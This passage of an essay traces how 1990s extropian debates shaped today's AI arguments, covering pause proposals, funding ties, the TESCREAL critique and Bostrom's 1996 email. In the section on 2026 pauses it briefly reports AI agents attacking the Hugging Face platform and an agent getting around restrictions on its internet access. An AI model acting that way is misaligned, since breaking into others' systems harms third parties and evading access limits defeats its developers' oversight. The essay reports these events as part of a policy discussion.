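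Bostrom warned that a pause could go wrong in many ways. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to the military or to less careful countries. Computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast after the pause ended. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban, which More's rule about review dates was meant to prevent.

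### When future people count

More's argument from ageing and Bostrom's recent calculations are both about people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing existential risk could be worth very long delays. Suppose that civilisation could last for a billion years and would be about equally valuable in each. A delay of one year would lose a billionth of that value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of it, which is worth a delay of

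0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

By this standard, the deaths during a century-long pause hardly affect the decision. Many people would find that monstrous, because it lets billions of actual people die for the sake of people who may never exist. Others would find it equally monstrous to risk the whole human future so that people alive now can live longer.

Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future might oppose a long pause, because it could end in a permanent ban or in a dictatorship strong enough to enforce one. Either might stop humanity from ever developing further, which Bostrom also counts as an existential disaster.

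Bostrom hasn't said that only the present generation matters. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the question for future generations too, but had set that aside because the text was already so long. A reader on the forum LessWrong still expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral viewpoint all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible one.

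In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticised Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as arguments for accelerating AI. He found that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment.

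Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. These pauses are better evidence of what a developer will do than a public statement, because the company loses time by pausing.

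They are still far from the treaty Yudkowsky wants. OpenAI paused in response to particular failures and planned to resume once it had better safeguards, which is closer to Bostrom's advice. Others saw less need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

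If a two-week pause delayed superintelligence by two weeks, it would need to reduce the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by about 0.03 percentage points to break even. But if one company pauses and its rivals don't, superintelligence may arrive just as soon, built by the company least willing to wait.

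## How much of the AI debate descends from the extropians, and does it matter?

In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies disagreed in public about questions that a few extropians had argued over on an email list in the 1990s. Separate groups can come to the same questions, so the resemblance is only a reason to look for people, organisations or money that connected the list to the companies. Both admirers and critics of the movement, however, take it as a sign of the movement's influence.

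### From the mailing list to the companies

Some connections are direct. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, hoping to make transhumanism more respectable to academics. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg worked for many years. The title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) lists Hanson as a research associate of Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky as a research fellow of MIRI, which published the book. The two had argued about explosive growth on the list in 1998, and by 2013 both belonged to institutes started by people from the list.

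The funding is harder to trace. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million, according to Globaia's web page *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which summarises a critical paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres. The guide mentions the money in its entry for 2000 but doesn't date the gifts, so we can't conclude from it that Thiel helped to start the institute.

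The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit. After the 2010 summit, Demis Hassabis approached Thiel about DeepMind, a company Hassabis was starting with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Thiel invested early, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

A conference run by Yudkowsky's institute helped an AI company find one of its first investors. Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere, and taking it didn't commit him to the extropians' philosophy. But human-level AI was an unfashionable goal in 2010, and he probably had few other places to meet a rich man who already took it seriously.

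The later links are weaker. Musk and Thiel were among the people who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year, mostly from people whom Globaia connects with the same ideas. But Sam Bankman-Fried's companies provided $500 million of that (71%), and he was four years old when the list's public record begins. His connection was through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.

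Globaia also lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, under Musk's company xAI. According to Globaia's own note, the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. That links the two organizations, but it doesn't mean any of the money reached xAI.

### What the popular histories assume

The novelist Jon Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, began his history with Yudkowsky, a "teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list in the 1990s. Evans traced effective altruism, the AI risk movement, several cults and Bitcoin back to that moment, partly through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which introduced many readers to his ideas about reasoning. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) continued the history up to the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

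In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) wrote that he was constantly surprised, when reading the archive, to find modern arguments about AI already present in 1996. He counted Minsky among the list's prominent members, although Minsky's documented role was adviser to the institute. He also wrote that all three likely candidates for Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, had been members. A reader of the LessWrong copy of his post replied that there was decent evidence for a fourth candidate, a British man.

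Max More was less cautious. In his comment on Roots of Progress, he said that Finney and several other extropians "created Bitcoin". He added that the novelist Charles Stross had said the ideas in *Accelerando* came from years of reading the list, and that Silicon Valley later gave millions to organisations that "grew out of our movement". He knows who took part, but he has an interest in the movement getting credit.

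| Claim | What the record supports | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The list produced the AI risk movement (Evans) | Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued there and later founded institutes | Nobody else would have started a similar movement |
| The list produced effective altruism (Evans) | Effective altruists later took up AI risk, partly because of Yudkowsky and Bostrom | The movement depended on this, although it began in Oxford with a focus on global poverty |
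| Extropians created Bitcoin (More) | Finney was an early user, and other members worked on digital money | One or more of them was the anonymous inventor |
| The list had modern AI arguments by 1996 (Tabarrok) | The posts are in the archive | Later writers got the arguments from the list |

Anyone who searches 130,000 messages for today's arguments will find many of them. It is much harder to notice what the members never discussed, or to remember the predictions that led nowhere.

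### Older warnings and newer converts

The fear of superhuman machines is older than the list. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, written by Samuel Butler and signed "Cellarius". Butler thought machines were evolving so quickly that they would become humanity's masters, and he urged people to destroy them first.

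Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a 1951 lecture, where he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gave a machine a purpose had better be sure it was the purpose they really wanted. I. J. Good wrote in his 1965 article on the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later enthusiasts often forgot.

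These writers had already stated the main worry. The extropians' circle added a much more detailed argument about why a machine's goals might go wrong, and a few people willing to devote their careers to the problem.

Other researchers became worried through their work on machine learning. *Can Humanity Survive AI* calls Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, the most prominent AI researchers to join those who think AI could cause human extinction. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. He was worried partly because many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which human brains can't do.

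Neither man had been part of the extropian movement, but they weren't entirely independent of it either. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was well known by 2023, and both men had been able to hear its arguments for years. The new models may have led them to take seriously ideas they had previously dismissed.

### The critics' bundle

Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, have made the best-known criticism of this extropian influence. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the movement to improve human reasoning centered on Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

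The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that whenever they mentioned Bostrom, they had to say that he was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expected a singularity, knew the leading cosmist (Goertzel), had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. They had to give similar lists for other people.

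Their 2024 paper makes a much larger claim. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the paper argues that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in the eugenics tradition. Torres distinguished an earlier eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a later one, which aims to improve people through genetic engineering and other technologies. Julian Huxley, an early user of the word "transhumanism", connects the two because he became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

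Torres accepted that the newer version claims to leave the choice to individuals, but thought it would restrict freedom in practice. Parents might feel forced to choose improved traits for their children if every school and employer came to expect them.

The critics also argue that safety advocates have much in common with the people they oppose, despite their fear of AI. Torres told Truthdig that "doomers" and accelerationists imagine much the same digital, spacefaring future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse has encouraged members of these movements to try to build AGI first. Musk fits this description well. He signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and founded xAI three months later. The paper also argues that the humanity these movements hope to save leaves out Black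 and marginalised people.

The critics also complain that AGI is too poorly defined to test for safety, an objection that doesn't depend on any link to eugenics. Globaia quotes four definitions of AGI from prominent sources, and each describes a different machine. Engineers normally test whether a product does its job safely, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no particular job to check. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model for summarising papers, solving mathematical problems and more, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with it. Yudkowsky has a different objection, that nobody understands what is inside a "black box", but both are reasons not to build systems that their makers can't check.

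### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom sent the extropians' mailing list a message about offensive ways of stating one's beliefs. His example was the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people. He wrote that he believed this, then used a racial slur to show how listeners would understand it.

Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after learning that someone was looking through the archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and said he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups in average test scores, and would leave that question to others. Many critics thought he had apologised for the slur without clearly rejecting the claim. He later reported that an Oxford investigation had found that he was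 not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

Later that month, Truthdig published Torres's article "Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics". Its subheading said that the ideology gets its fuel "in part, from scientific racism". Torres found other messages in which leading members ranked races by intelligence, and some in which members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis.

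This is good evidence that some people on the list held racist beliefs, or at least enjoyed stating them, and felt able to do so there. It doesn't show how many of the 2,000 authors agreed. But Bostrom's message matters more than a random member's because he later founded an institute that helped decide which risks to humanity deserved attention.

### Carrico and Becker

Critics had attacked the movement's view of the future long before anyone coined TESCREAL. Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, spent much of the 2000s mocking what he called "superlative" talk about technology, which promises superintelligence, endless life and limitless wealth. In a comment on his blog post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a sympathetic transhumanist listed what he took to be Carrico's main objections. According to this list, Carrico thought transhumanists paid too little attention to mainstream scientists'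 doubts and to the politics of who would control new machines, and that the singularity had all the features of a religion, with superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh.

The transhumanist agreed about the scientists and much of the politics. He answered the charge of religion by saying that environmentalism and socialism resemble religions too, so people still had to examine the arguments themselves. He was baffled by the objection that fear of advanced AI had grown out of worries about computer viruses. That objection seems less strange after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although Carrico presumably meant it as a reason to worry less.

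Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacked the shared picture of the future in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that space empires and godlike AI are mostly fantasies, and that they let billionaires treat every human problem as a technical one. He is right that growth can't continue forever. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun produces about 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output after

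ln(1.9 × 10¹³) / ln(1.02) ≈ 1,500 years.

This is a problem for More's principle of Perpetual Progress, unless progress can continue without using more energy. It doesn't undermine the safety view, since an AI wouldn't need to colonise anything to kill people on Earth.

### What the replies get right

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepted that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

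Brennan objected that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. *Against TESCREALISM*, a post on the Bentham's Bulldog blog, admits that its writer did not know what roughly half of the seven movements were. Even Sirius, who had been close to transhumanism for decades, wondered in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* how many people accepted the whole bundle.

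People in the bundle have also long criticised each other. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) portrayed the extropians as wanting to advance every technology as fast as possible and abolish governments. The bundle is a poor guide to who agrees with whom on AI policy. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's.

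Max More complains that outsiders misdescribe transhumanism. In 2002 he told the list that a history of transhumanist politics by the sociologist James Hughes was still slanted after Hughes had corrected several errors. More's *H+: True Transhumanism*, a reply to the philosopher Don Ihde published by Metanexus, argued that the accusation of seeking paradise missed "real, existing transhumanist thought". In September 2025 More published another post on the subject, "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism".

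He has a good case about paradise, because his principles describe continual improvement with no perfect final state. His case is weaker for the early texts, since a reader of the 1992 principles, which listed "infinite existence" as a goal, could reasonably think of heaven.

The comparison with eugenics is also only partly fair to the extropians. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* judged that they shared the eugenicists' aim of engineering a superior species but differed greatly in method and spirit. H. G. Wells wanted a world state with a ministry of eugenics, whereas extropians wanted no state to have power over anyone's body and would have opposed California's forced sterilisations, which ran from 1909 to 1979. But their libertarian politics didn't stop some of them from believing that some races were inferior, as the emails show.

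### When an idea's origin matters

Astronomers still use Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, even though he also cast horoscopes. Likewise, nobody can refute the orthogonality thesis by citing Bostrom's old email, because the thesis contains no claim about race. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine the intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. To show that, they would have to find a false assumption that the work inherited.

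The descent may matter in at least one case. *Whose Safety?* argues that the bundle relies on the early eugenicists' conception of intelligence and IQ. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which doesn't require the concept of IQ. But some arguments for a very fast intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. Those arguments are weaker if intelligence is really a collection of separate skills. Hanson had made much the same objection to Yudkowsky without mentioning eugenics.

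An idea's origin also affects how much its popularity counts as evidence. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to worry about AI if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ten experts who became worried independently would multiply the odds of a real danger by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If nine had taken the idea from the tenth, the ten would multiply the odds by only 2. So it matters that Turing, Wiener and Good wrote before the list existed, and it matters how far Hinton and Bengio reached their views independently.

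Torres (2025) pointed out in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity in 2021, soon changed the date to 2025, and also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust his confidence about dates, but a weaker reason to reject his argument about goals, which doesn't depend on when anyone builds a superintelligence.

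### The questions they asked and the ones they missed

The movement's interests help explain which questions its members asked early. People who hoped to live as software had a personal reason to care about the moral status of software. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes that the World Transhumanist Association's declaration supported the well-being of all sentience, including any in "artificial intellects". In a later survey, 70% of the association's members supported human rights for robots that think and feel like humans and aren't a threat to them.

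They also imagined that a small group, or even one person, might build the first superintelligence. A commenter on Carrico's blog remembered a programmer from Yudkowsky's circle who in 2004 blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI. The commenter, who didn't look up the post, recalled that nobody on the mailing list had seemed to find the remark outrageous. People who think a lone programmer might build an AI naturally concentrate on which goals the programmer should give it, and have much less reason to ask who will own the data centres or do the tedious work of preparing the training data.

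Globaia cites a 2023 *Time* investigation that found OpenAI's filters depended on Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The extropians could hardly have foreseen this work in the 1990s, so its absence from the list isn't strong evidence of callousness. According to *Views on AI aren't binary*, some critics say the focus on extinction continues because it is the only AI harm likely to reach the elite. That may be part of the reason, although extinction would kill Kenyan data workers too.

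Gebru told Truthdig that for years she could ignore people who thought saving the world from AI was the most important task, because they were on the fringe of her field, but that she can't now because they are behind so much of its funding. The effects can reach people who have no interest in superintelligence. According to Globaia, an executive at Lesan AI, a small company that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages.
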